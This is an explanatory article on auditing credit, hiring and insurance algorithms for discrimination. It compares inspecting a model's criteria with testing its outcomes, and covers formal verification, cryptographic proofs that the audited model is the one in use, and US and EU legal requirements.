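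Updating the models did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. Davis and colleagues recalibrated a model whenever its predictions for the whole population had deteriorated, which is how hospitals usually maintain such models. In the pneumonia model, this improved predictions for Black and white patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. It also helped men more than women, so the gap in the quality of their predicted risks stayed about as large as at the start. The study was exploratory and involved many comparisons, so the individual trends are less certain than the general finding that gaps can widen or narrow.

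Changes can also be sudden. Davis and colleagues mention a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic because the patients and their symptoms had changed, and the hospital temporarily switched it off. A similar change might explain why the bias reversed in Amsterdam's pilot, but nobody has established that.

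### People who see the score and its reasons

In all these examples, the score alone determines the decision. In practice, a loan officer or judge often sees the score and then decides. One hope for readable models is that these people will notice when the model is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

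People who saw a model with two variables and their weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The same happened in the second experiment, which used typical US prices, and in the fourth.

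The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and in the fourth for people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. The researchers themselves had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, so the weights were useful for finding faults even though they apparently distracted people who were estimating a price.

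More recent experiments give mixed results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked made smaller errors on average when predicting demand for bikes, perhaps because they learned from the model's curves how demand behaves. But the experiment didn't measure whether people caught rare large errors.

Clear explanations can also help people notice bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), 818 people without expertise in machine learning judged loan models using charts that explained individual decisions. Clearer charts made people more likely to notice bias and less likely to trust a biased model, though the effects were fairly small. A chart that made the same bias less noticeable also raised trust, so someone who wants a model approved could choose that chart.

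People find it much harder to recognise a proxy than a protected attribute. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people loan applications with a biased model's predictions. The model predicted that 60% of men would repay on time, but only 40% of women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw a proxy for it, the applicant's university. The model was less likely to predict on-time repayment for applicants from women's colleges.

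A chart of how much each variable contributed to the model's prediction made people more aware of the unfairness when it listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who saw only the prediction. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues think the chart may have helped people justify the model's decisions to themselves. When the researchers added information to the university version, for example about the model's bias and which colleges mostly women attend, people recognised the unfairness more often and accepted more women.

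Accurate information can even hide an obvious fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody would pass. One group saw only who had built the model, the candidates' profiles and the predictions. Another also saw the accuracy figures, charts of the candidates' characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed which variables the model used.

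The people with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups that saw more. No participant worked out the whole rule. The participants relied on eight example candidates, which an audit would not normally do. Still, an auditor who receives a thick file from a provider should check whether it contains the actual criteria.

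The participants in most of these studies were laypeople recruited online. A trained auditor with a few weeks would presumably do better, but a loan officer with forty applications to review might not.

### Is it better to remove every proxy?

Trying to close such gaps by removing every variable that reveals a protected attribute can make a model less accurate and still leave the attribute predictable. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. In the experiments in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), removing the sensitive attributes and the variables most closely correlated with them from a dataset made every classifier less accurate, and the remaining variables could still be used to predict the sensitive attributes.

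Gillis calls this whole approach the "input fallacy". She argues that allowing only traditional, pre-approved variables would make predictions much less accurate and could shut out the people whom those variables have always served badly. Suppose 100 applicants from group B have no credit card, 80 of them would repay, and the lender wants a repayment rate of at least 90%. If the lender can see their rent payments, it finds 70 people with a clean record, of whom 67 would repay, and approves them. If a reviewer rejects rent payments as a proxy for group membership, because more people in group B rent, the lender cannot tell the 100 applicants apart and refuses them all.

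The example of the two police districts similarly shows that an auditor can't decide whether to remove a proxy by looking at the variable alone, because the answer can depend on the label the model is trained to predict. If the model could learn from offences instead of arrests, it would forecast five offences for the person in the heavily policed district and seven for the other, so knowing the district would help the first person. Removing the district as a proxy for ethnic origin would then harm the people it was supposed to protect, whereas removing it helps them when the label is arrests.

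Sharma proposes to alter proxies instead of deleting them. A lender could, for example, cap the length of an applicant's credit history at a value that no longer gives away old age. In the general method, a second model calculates a correction from the applicant's other variables:

adjusted value = original value + g(other variables)

g is trained to make the variable reveal less about group membership while keeping the correction small. In Sharma's tests on synthetic data and one public dataset, the adjusted variables did reveal less about it, and predictions were still better than with the variables left out. But g can be a neural network or a set of boosted trees, so the adjusted variable no longer has a simple meaning. An auditor who could understand "months at address" would now have to examine g as well. The method also doesn't remove what the other variables reveal in combination.

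Even a large gap in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination. Davis and colleagues note that some gaps are to be expected when a model uses one threshold for groups with different rates of the outcome it predicts. The loan rule that approves 58% of group A and 34% of group B could fit either of two situations. In the first, people who have recently moved default more often in both groups. In the second, this is true only in group A, while people in group B move because their leases are short and repay as reliably as those who haven't moved. The weights and approval rates are the same in both situations, but in the second the lender turns away good customers from group B over a factor that doesn't predict whether they will default.

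Researchers disagree about how to tell such cases apart. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose a statistical test of each variable to ensure that a model does not systematically penalise otherwise qualified members of a protected group. The lender would check whether payers from group B have spent less time at their addresses than equally reliable payers from the other group. Gillis (2020), in *Discriminating Credit Algorithms*, would instead start with the gap in outcomes and ask whether it comes from differences between people that the regulator considers legitimate. The first approach examines criteria and the second examines decisions, but the lender would need repayment records from both groups for either.

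## When can inspection replace tests, and when can it only direct them?

Not every claim about a lender's rule needs repayment records. Some claims hold whoever applies, and an auditor can settle those without test cases.

### Claims that hold for every applicant

Suppose the lender uses this additive model and approves everyone who scores at least 40:

score = 10 + f(income) + g(months at address) − 15 × missed payments

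Here f gives half a point per €1,000 of yearly income, up to €60,000, and g gives a quarter of a point per month, up to 80 months. The highest possible score is therefore 10 + 30 + 20 = 60.

| Claim | Does reading the model settle it? |
|---|---|
| Two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score | Yes, because sex is not in the formula |
| More income never lowers the score if nothing else changes | Yes, because f never falls |
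| The lender refuses everyone with two or more missed payments | Yes, because they score at most 30 |
| The lender approves women and men equally often | No, this needs data on applicants |
| The people it refuses would have defaulted more often | No, this needs repayment records |
| The missed payments on file really happened | No, this needs a check of the files |

Flip tests could not establish the claim about sex as firmly as inspection unless they covered every possible applicant. But the auditor has to read everything between the application form and the decision, not only the formula. The lender's software might send applicants with the title "Mrs" to a different scorecard, or a loan officer might overrule the score. Even if sex is absent from the whole process, the rule can still put women at a disadvantage through proxies.

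The claim about income depends on the form of the model. Suppose the lender adds a pair term that subtracts 0.6 points per €1,000 of income, up to €60,000, from applicants who moved in the past year. An auditor who looked only at the curve f would see that it still rises, and would miss that recent movers now lose 0.1 points for every extra €1,000. A recent mover who earns €50,000 scores 2 points less than one who earns €30,000.

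Even without the pair term, the guarantee holds only if nothing but income changes. Someone who leaves an address after 60 months for a job that pays €50,000 instead of €40,000 gains 5 points for income and loses 15 for residence.

### How a solver proves a claim about a neural network

Nobody can read such guarantees off the weights of an ordinary neural network, but a computer can sometimes prove them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, use a requirement called individual fairness:

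| F(x, z₁) − F(x, z₂) | ≤ ε for every x, z₁ and z₂

Here F is the network's output, x is a person's permitted variables, and z₁ and z₂ are any two sets of protected attributes. With ε = 0.05, changing someone's sex or ethnic origin may move their score by at most 5 percentage points.

The solver looks for a counterexample by making two copies of the network and giving them the same x but different z. In many networks, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once the solver has assumed which neurons are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve.

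Take a network with a single neuron:

h = max(0, m + 2s − 3)

where m is the number of missed payments and s is 0 for men and 1 for women. The lender refuses anyone with h of at least 1. The solver has four cases to examine:

| Man's neuron | Woman's neuron | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | m ≤ 1 | The lender approves both |
| Off | On | 1 < m ≤ 3 | The lender refuses only the woman |
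| On | Off | m > 3 and m ≤ 1 | Impossible |
| On | On | m > 3 | The lender refuses both |

The solver can stop at m = 2 because it has found a counterexample. If none of the four cases had contained one, checking them all would have been a proof. With 50 neurons each, the two copies have 100 on-off switches and about 10³⁰ combinations, so a solver must rule out huge numbers of them at once.

Solvers can find cases that random tests miss. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) examined four small networks that predict whether a bank's customers will sign up for a service. No prediction changed in 100 rounds of 100 random flip tests on age. For each network, a solver-based search then found a customer whose prediction changed with age, although one search took ten hours.

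Proving that there is no counterexample is harder than finding one. Huang and colleagues took five networks and set all the weights attached to age to zero, so that age could not affect the output. Their tool confirmed this for only two of the networks within its 30-minute limit, and one of those proofs finished two seconds before the limit. An auditor who read the first layer's weights would have seen the zeros at once.

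A search that runs out of time proves nothing, and Huang and colleagues count such runs as inconclusive. Akash and colleagues, however, describe two of their 20 networks as certified even though another solver found counterexamples in both, and they don't reconcile these results. An auditor who receives a certificate should ask whether the solver finished. The proof also covers only the encoded network and input range, and the running software may differ from that encoding in details such as rounding.

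A counterexample gives little indication of how bad the problem is, so Akash and colleagues search around each one for the worst case. In one network trained on census data, changing only the protected attributes could put the same person's score into any of 19 bands, each 5 percentage points wide. Only about 4 of the 2,245 counterexamples they found in that network were that extreme.

### What size of model can the tools handle?

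The networks that Akash and colleagues checked had between 10 and 318 neurons. In September 2026, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues) reported results for two networks with 24 and 50 neurons. For 87 to 89% of the people tested, the tool certified that changing only the protected attribute would not change the prediction, taking less than a second per person. When the other variables could also vary slightly, the share fell, reaching 22 to 27% at the widest range, and the larger network took 99 seconds per person.

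These certificates cover one person at a time. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls this local individual fairness, as opposed to global fairness, which covers every possible input and is needed to support a claim about all applicants.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) study models made of many decision trees. They estimate how many regions of the input space contain a possible person whose output would change substantially if a chosen variable changed. Their tool solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, on models with 10 to 100 trees. It solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 split conditions. Rotterdam's model, with up to 4,500 questions, would probably have been too large for this method, though finding a single counterexample is easier than counting regions. Even an exact count wouldn't show how many people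 are affected, since some regions may contain no real people.

Tumlin and colleagues' tool can't yet handle attention, a central part of modern language models. An auditor of a large language model can therefore use concepts found in the activations to choose what to test, but can't yet use them to prove a claim about every applicant.

### Using published statistics instead of individual files

Checking a claim about groups always requires information about the population, but not a record of every person. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the statistical parity gap from a network's weights and two statistics for each variable. These are the difference between the two groups' averages and the furthest that anyone's value lies from their group's average. The limit holds for any population with those statistics.

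They point out that no such guarantee could hold for every population unless the model were trivial, such as one that approves everybody. The real gap may also be much smaller than the limit, so a high limit is a reason to test rather than proof of discrimination.

### Is the inspected model the one in use?

All this work is wasted if the provider runs a different model. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, note that an auditor with black-box access can't verify a platform's documentation, so they trust only the answers to their own queries. Cryptography offers a way to trust more than that. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

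1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, and the provider can't feasibly find a second model that matches it.
2. The provider shows that the committed model has the required property. If it wants to keep the weights secret, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
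3. For each later decision, the provider proves that the committed model produced this output from this input.

If the provider lets the auditor see the weights, the auditor can simply inspect them and check that they match the code.

The commitment is the cheap part. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a provider pays for the commitment to its weights once and can reuse it in later audits. Proving every decision costs far more, typically at least 1,000 times the original computation, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects times for several systems, and Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, adds a projection for GPT-2-Small, a language model from 2019. The hardware differs, so the times are only a rough guide:

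| What the provider proves | Model | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | VGG-16, an image network | 2.2 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| One run of the model | GPT-2-Small, 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes (projected) | Wang |
| One token | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| A run over 2,048 tokens | A language model with 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | *Toward Web 4.0* |
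| A limit on the gap between groups | A network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |

This would be practical for a lender with a small scoring model, and perhaps for a few contested decisions by a larger one, but it isn't yet practical for the largest models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

Checking only a sample takes much less computation. *OATH* (2024), by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, lets the provider answer clients without a full proof each time, but records the queries so that the provider can't alter them later. The auditor then demands proofs for a random sample. According to Zhang and colleagues, this reduces the number of proofs from one million to 7,600. The average time per query was 0.005 seconds for logistic regression and 9.7 seconds for a network with 42.5 million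 parameters. Because the sample consists of real clients' queries, the audit also measures the gap between groups among the people the model serves.

Anchuri and colleagues check a sample of the calculation instead. The provider commits to all the activations behind an answer, and the checker follows one random path from the output back to the input, recalculating each neuron on the way. This takes milliseconds and, in their experiments, caught every substitute model that behaved very differently from the original. It gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and it reveals some of the model's internal values.

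An auditor who has a copy of the model may not need any of this. If the log is genuine, it is enough to rerun a sample of the logged decisions and compare the outputs with those recorded.

None of these methods shows that an applicant's data were correct, that a loan officer followed the score, or that no other program changed the input first. A commitment to the weights covers the rest of the pipeline only if the provider includes it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves an earlier step, that a boosted-tree model came from a stated training procedure on a committed dataset. This required replacing the usual arithmetic, which changed accuracy by less than 1%. But the proof is valid even if the label in that dataset measures the wrong thing.

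Luck and colleagues also warn that a certificate based on test data may not hold for new applicants if the provider knew the data beforehand. The provider should therefore commit to the model before the auditor chooses the test cases. A completed proof about every input doesn't have this weakness, because there are no test cases to prepare for.

### A combined procedure

The two kinds of check fit together in this order:

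1. Write down the claims and separate those about every input from those about a population.
2. Have the provider commit to the model and the rest of the pipeline.
3. Settle the claims about every input by reading the rule or running a solver, and note where the solver gave up.
4. List the suspects. These may include strong proxies, odd jumps in a curve, groups with little training data (such as Rotterdam's 52 people under 27) and the regions the solver left undecided. For each, write down which variable to change and what should happen.
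5. Spend some of the queries on that list.
6. Spend the rest on a random sample of the people the system serves.

A program can carry out part of the fifth step. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) starts from a person's data and repeatedly adjusts them to make the prediction depend more on protected attributes, then tests similar profiles. It trains its own network on the user's data, so the faults it finds may not exist in the deployed model.

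Their results also illustrate why the random sample is necessary. On census data, race had an importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, the strongest variable, so a reviewer would probably have left race off the list. Yet of the two racial groupings they compared, one received favourable predictions at only 0.56 times the rate of the other.

### Dividing 5,000 queries

Suppose the auditor can submit 5,000 applications and recognises a faulty decision on sight. Inspection has produced a list of ten suspect groups, each making up 2% of applications. A fault affects 0.1% of all applications. Either the list is right and the whole fault lies in one of the ten groups, where it affects one application in 20, or the list is wrong and the fault lies entirely outside them.

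The table gives the chance of seeing at least one faulty decision, for this fault and for one that is ten times rarer:

| Plan | 0.1% fault, list right | 0.1% fault, list wrong | 0.01% fault, list right | 0.01% fault, list wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random | 99.3% | 99.3% | 39% | 39% |
| 200 in each group, 3,000 random | Over 99.9% | 95.0% | 73% | 26% |
| 500 in each group, none random | Over 99.9% | 0% | 92% | 0% |

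Random testing alone already works very well for the 0.1% fault. If the auditor only wants to see the fault once, the mixed plan is better only when the list has more than an 86% chance of being right, which is high for a list of suspicions. But when the list is right, the mixed plan produces an average of 13 examples instead of 5, which makes it easier to work out who is affected.

For the rarer fault, the mixed plan is already better if the list has a 29% chance of being right. So directed testing is most valuable for faults that a random sample would probably miss. Testing only what is on the list is hard to justify in either case, because it would miss any fault that inspection had overlooked.

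In practice, the auditor often can't recognise a faulty decision on sight, because a wrongly refused applicant looks much like any other refused applicant. The auditor therefore has to run flip tests. If any of five variables might be responsible, each applicant takes six queries, so 5,000 queries cover only 833 people. The chance that random testing catches the 0.1% fault then falls from 99.3% to 57%. If inspection has correctly identified the variable, each applicant takes only two queries and the chance is 92%, even if the auditor doesn't know which group is affected.

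The auditor must leave the directed queries out of any estimate of refusal rates, because they over-represent the suspect groups. The 3,000 random queries can also be used for this estimate. If they split evenly between two groups, each group has 1,500, slightly fewer than the 1,560 needed to detect the difference between approval rates of 50% and 45%. If the random sample reveals a fault that was not on the list, the auditor should go back to the model to look for the cause, because the sample will contain only about three examples of that fault.

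## Do laws and supervisors accept a review of criteria in place of outcome tests?

Auditors can rarely choose how to divide 5,000 queries, because laws and supervisors often set what an audit must contain. Their requirements differ considerably, sometimes even for the same company.

| Regime | What it asks about criteria | What it asks about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| US federal credit discrimination rules since July 2026 | Whether the lender discriminated on purpose | Unequal effects alone are no longer a violation |
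| US guidance on bank models | Whether the design makes sense | Whether predictions came true |
| US insurance rate review | Rating variables and model documentation | Claims costs; in Colorado and New York also differences between groups |
| New York City's hiring law | A notice to candidates | Selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity |
| EU data protection law | An explanation of how the system used one person's data | No group figures |
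| EU AI Act, for credit and hiring from December 2027 | Documentation of the design and the data | Tests, including tests for bias |

### Why the type of discrimination matters

An investigator looking for direct discrimination can start with the algorithm's rules, because a rule that gave men extra points would prove it without a count of refusals. The first sign of indirect discrimination is usually a difference in results, such as the lender's refusal rates of 25% and 40%.

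Those rates are only the start of a legal case, because the lender can try to justify its rule. The two sides then argue about whether a recent move predicts default, and whether the lender could predict it as well with a variable that hurts group B less. So a case about indirect discrimination needs evidence about both outcomes and criteria, while a case about direct discrimination can sometimes rest on the rule alone.

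Some cases depend on the developers' intent, which an investigator can't determine from a model's weights. Length of residence could have the same weight whether the developers included it to keep out group B or because they had noticed that it predicted default. The investigator would need the developers' emails and their notes on how they chose the variables.

Zuiderveen Borgesius also points out that most non-discrimination statutes don't apply when a system sorts people into new classes unrelated to any protected attribute. If both ethnic groups in a town moved house equally often, the lender's rule could pass both kinds of check and still be very unfair to people who had just moved.

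### The US drops the "effects test" for credit

US lawyers call indirect discrimination "disparate impact", and in lending they call the check for it the "effects test". Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to this test since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules on disparate impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations.

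The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed the regulation itself. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21, states that the effects test does not apply under the Act. By then the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (described in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)).

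Refusal rates of 25% and 40% could have started a case against the lender under the old text, but under the new text they can't establish a violation by themselves. A lender that chose length of residence to exclude an ethnic group would still be discriminating intentionally. If a model selected the same proxy without anyone intending it, that probably wouldn't count as intentional discrimination.

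The CFPB has stopped asking about outcomes across the population, so it no longer needs the data to answer that question. This change makes criteria more important to a federal credit investigation, but it isn't a finding that inspecting criteria can replace outcome tests.

Courts may still reverse the change. Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on May 27, 2026. The companies help lenders find bias in credit models, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) explains, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file briefs until January 12, 2027. According to a later Consumer Finance Monitor post (2026), the case will likely reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well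 side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The change has limits because Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. States can also set their own rules. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has required notices about AI in employment decisions and prohibited its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The Act regulates both outcomes and criteria, since it covers AI that has the effect of discriminating and separately bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class.

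### What bank supervisors want to know about a model

Besides discrimination, US bank supervisors also worry that a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on this risk, which dated from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides the validation of a model into separate parts, two of which roughly correspond to the two kinds of audit.

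A review of **conceptual soundness** assesses how the developers built the model, including their modeling choices, assumptions, judgments, selection of data and testing during development. The reviewer can examine the theory behind the design of some models, but for others the agencies consider it more practical to use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For example, a bank would check whether about 5% of the borrowers its model rated at a 5% risk of default did default. If the results repeatedly fall outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model.

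A third part, ongoing monitoring, is for checking whether the model still works after customers, products or markets have changed. The agencies don't present any of these parts as a substitute for another. They add that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment. Experts can also catch problems that outcomes analysis misses, as they did with asthma in the pneumonia model.

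Neither part tests for fairness. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and outcomes analysis needn't compare groups. A bank that checked only how often its refusals were correct would miss the unequal false positive rates in the earlier table of 200 borrowers.

Banks often buy models from vendors who keep the code, data or method secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the same principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor's model, including its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and monitoring its results. The agencies don't explain how a bank should judge the soundness of a model it can't inspect. The bank could submit invented applicants and plot the average responses, but that would not let it check the vendor's choice of label or training data.

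The guidance is not binding. The agencies will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The definition of "model" also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the lender's three-line card might not count if somebody made up the points. Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are excluded too, on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly. Banks must decide for themselves what controls these systems need. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these two types. The same bulletin withdrew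 the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

### Apple Card: a regulator that examined both

The New York State Department of Financial Services used both kinds of evidence to investigate Apple Card before the federal change. In November 2019, a software developer complained on Twitter that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, set the limits.

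The department published its findings in March 2021. To check the criteria, it reviewed the bank's lending policies and records and asked for the reasons for the decisions people had complained about. The bank could cite factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their money could still have very different credit histories, for example if one was only an authorised user on the other's card.

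It also tested outcomes, using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, and found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. It concluded that the bank had not broken fair lending law, but criticised its customer service and lack of transparency.

The figures for 400,000 people were no substitute for explaining to a particular woman why her limit was low, and such explanations could not have shown how the bank treated women in general.

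But comparing people with similar credit characteristics misses any disadvantage that arises because groups differ in those characteristics. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 50% of the others, regardless of sex, and that 60% of men but only 45% of women have a long history. The lender will approve 74% of men and 68% of women, yet a comparison of women and men with similar histories will find no gap. Whether the 6-point difference is acceptable depends on how well a long history predicts repayment for each sex. The department itself said that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed modernising.

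### Insurance: reading the variables before the price applies

US regulators have more experience reviewing criteria in insurance than in any other industry. States regulate insurance, and their laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". To change its car insurance prices, an insurer files its rating plan with the state. Some states make the insurer wait for approval before using the new rates, while others let it start sooner.

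When a plan is based on a statistical model, reviewers can ask which variables the model uses, where the data came from, what weight each variable gets and how certain that weight is. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, published a long checklist of such questions in 2020. It includes asking the insurer for a rational explanation of why a variable should raise or lower expected claims. If a reviewer had asked the same question about asthma in the pneumonia model, they would have found the problem.

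California goes further and regulates the weights given to rating factors. Under a law that voters passed in 1988, a driver's safety record must count most in the price of car insurance, followed by annual mileage and then years of driving experience. This requirement applies to the rating plan, but measuring how much a factor counts still requires data on the insured drivers.

"Unfairly discriminatory" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, usually referring to price differences that don't match differences in expected costs. If drivers who have recently moved have 20% higher claims costs, an insurer that charges them 20% more passes, even if one ethnic group moves far more often. An insurer that charges them 35% more may fail. Reviewers therefore use data on one outcome, the cost of claims, but they can approve every variable without learning how prices differ between ethnic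 groups.

Two states have added that comparison for some kinds of insurance and data:

- **Colorado** passed a law in 2021 on insurers' use of external consumer data and of algorithms that rely on it. Unfair discrimination under this law has three elements: the data correlate with a protected attribute, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome goes beyond what the link with insurance costs can justify. The commissioner writes the detailed rules for each type of insurance. A 2023 draft on testing by life insurers started with outcomes. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, compare approval rates, and examine individual variables only if they found a significant gap of at least 5 percentage points.
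- **New York** told insurers in a circular letter of July 2024 to check whether such data and AI systems have a disproportionate adverse effect on protected groups. If they do, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation and for a less discriminatory alternative. A circular letter explains how the regulator reads existing law, so it carries less weight than a statute.

The Colorado draft reverses the order in which rate reviewers usually work. An insurer whose test shows no gap wouldn't have to search hundreds of variables for proxies. But if the test misses a gap, perhaps because estimates of race from names and addresses are often wrong, the variables would go unexamined.

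### New York City's hiring law: ratios without reasons

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, relies on outcome figures. According to the rules collected in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

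If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all candidates. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark and does not require the employer to act on a low ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

An impact ratio based on the median score can understate the gap in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 45/55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

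The auditor does not have to find out which variables the tool uses. The law separately requires employers to tell candidates in advance which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A candidate may therefore read a list of criteria and the public may read a table of ratios, but nobody has to explain how the criteria affect the ratios. For example, an employer who published a ratio of 0.6 for one group would not have to explain what caused it.

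The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller also criticised the handling of complaints and found inaccurate reviews of whether companies had complied (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

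The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer who publishes nothing is breaking the law or does not use such a tool. This is a failure of enforcement, so it is little evidence about whether impact ratios are a good measure. A law that required employers to publish their criteria would have had the same problem. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

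### What the EU's highest court wants explained

European data protection law gives individuals a right to learn the logic behind an automated decision about them, which none of these US regimes offers in the same form. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the score didn't explain the refusal. She asked for the logic behind the assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

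According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled on February 27, 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

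The lender could easily tell an applicant what would have changed its decision. An applicant who has lived at her address for 14 months, has no old credit card and has a clean year scores 40 of the 80 points she needs. The lender could tell her that ten more months at the address would have raised her score to 90 and got her the loan. If it used a neural network, it could find such an answer by rerunning the model with changed data.

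A general brochure about credit scoring would not meet the "actually applied" condition, and neither would a description of a model the company no longer uses. But the customer has to trust the company's description unless an authority or a court checks it.

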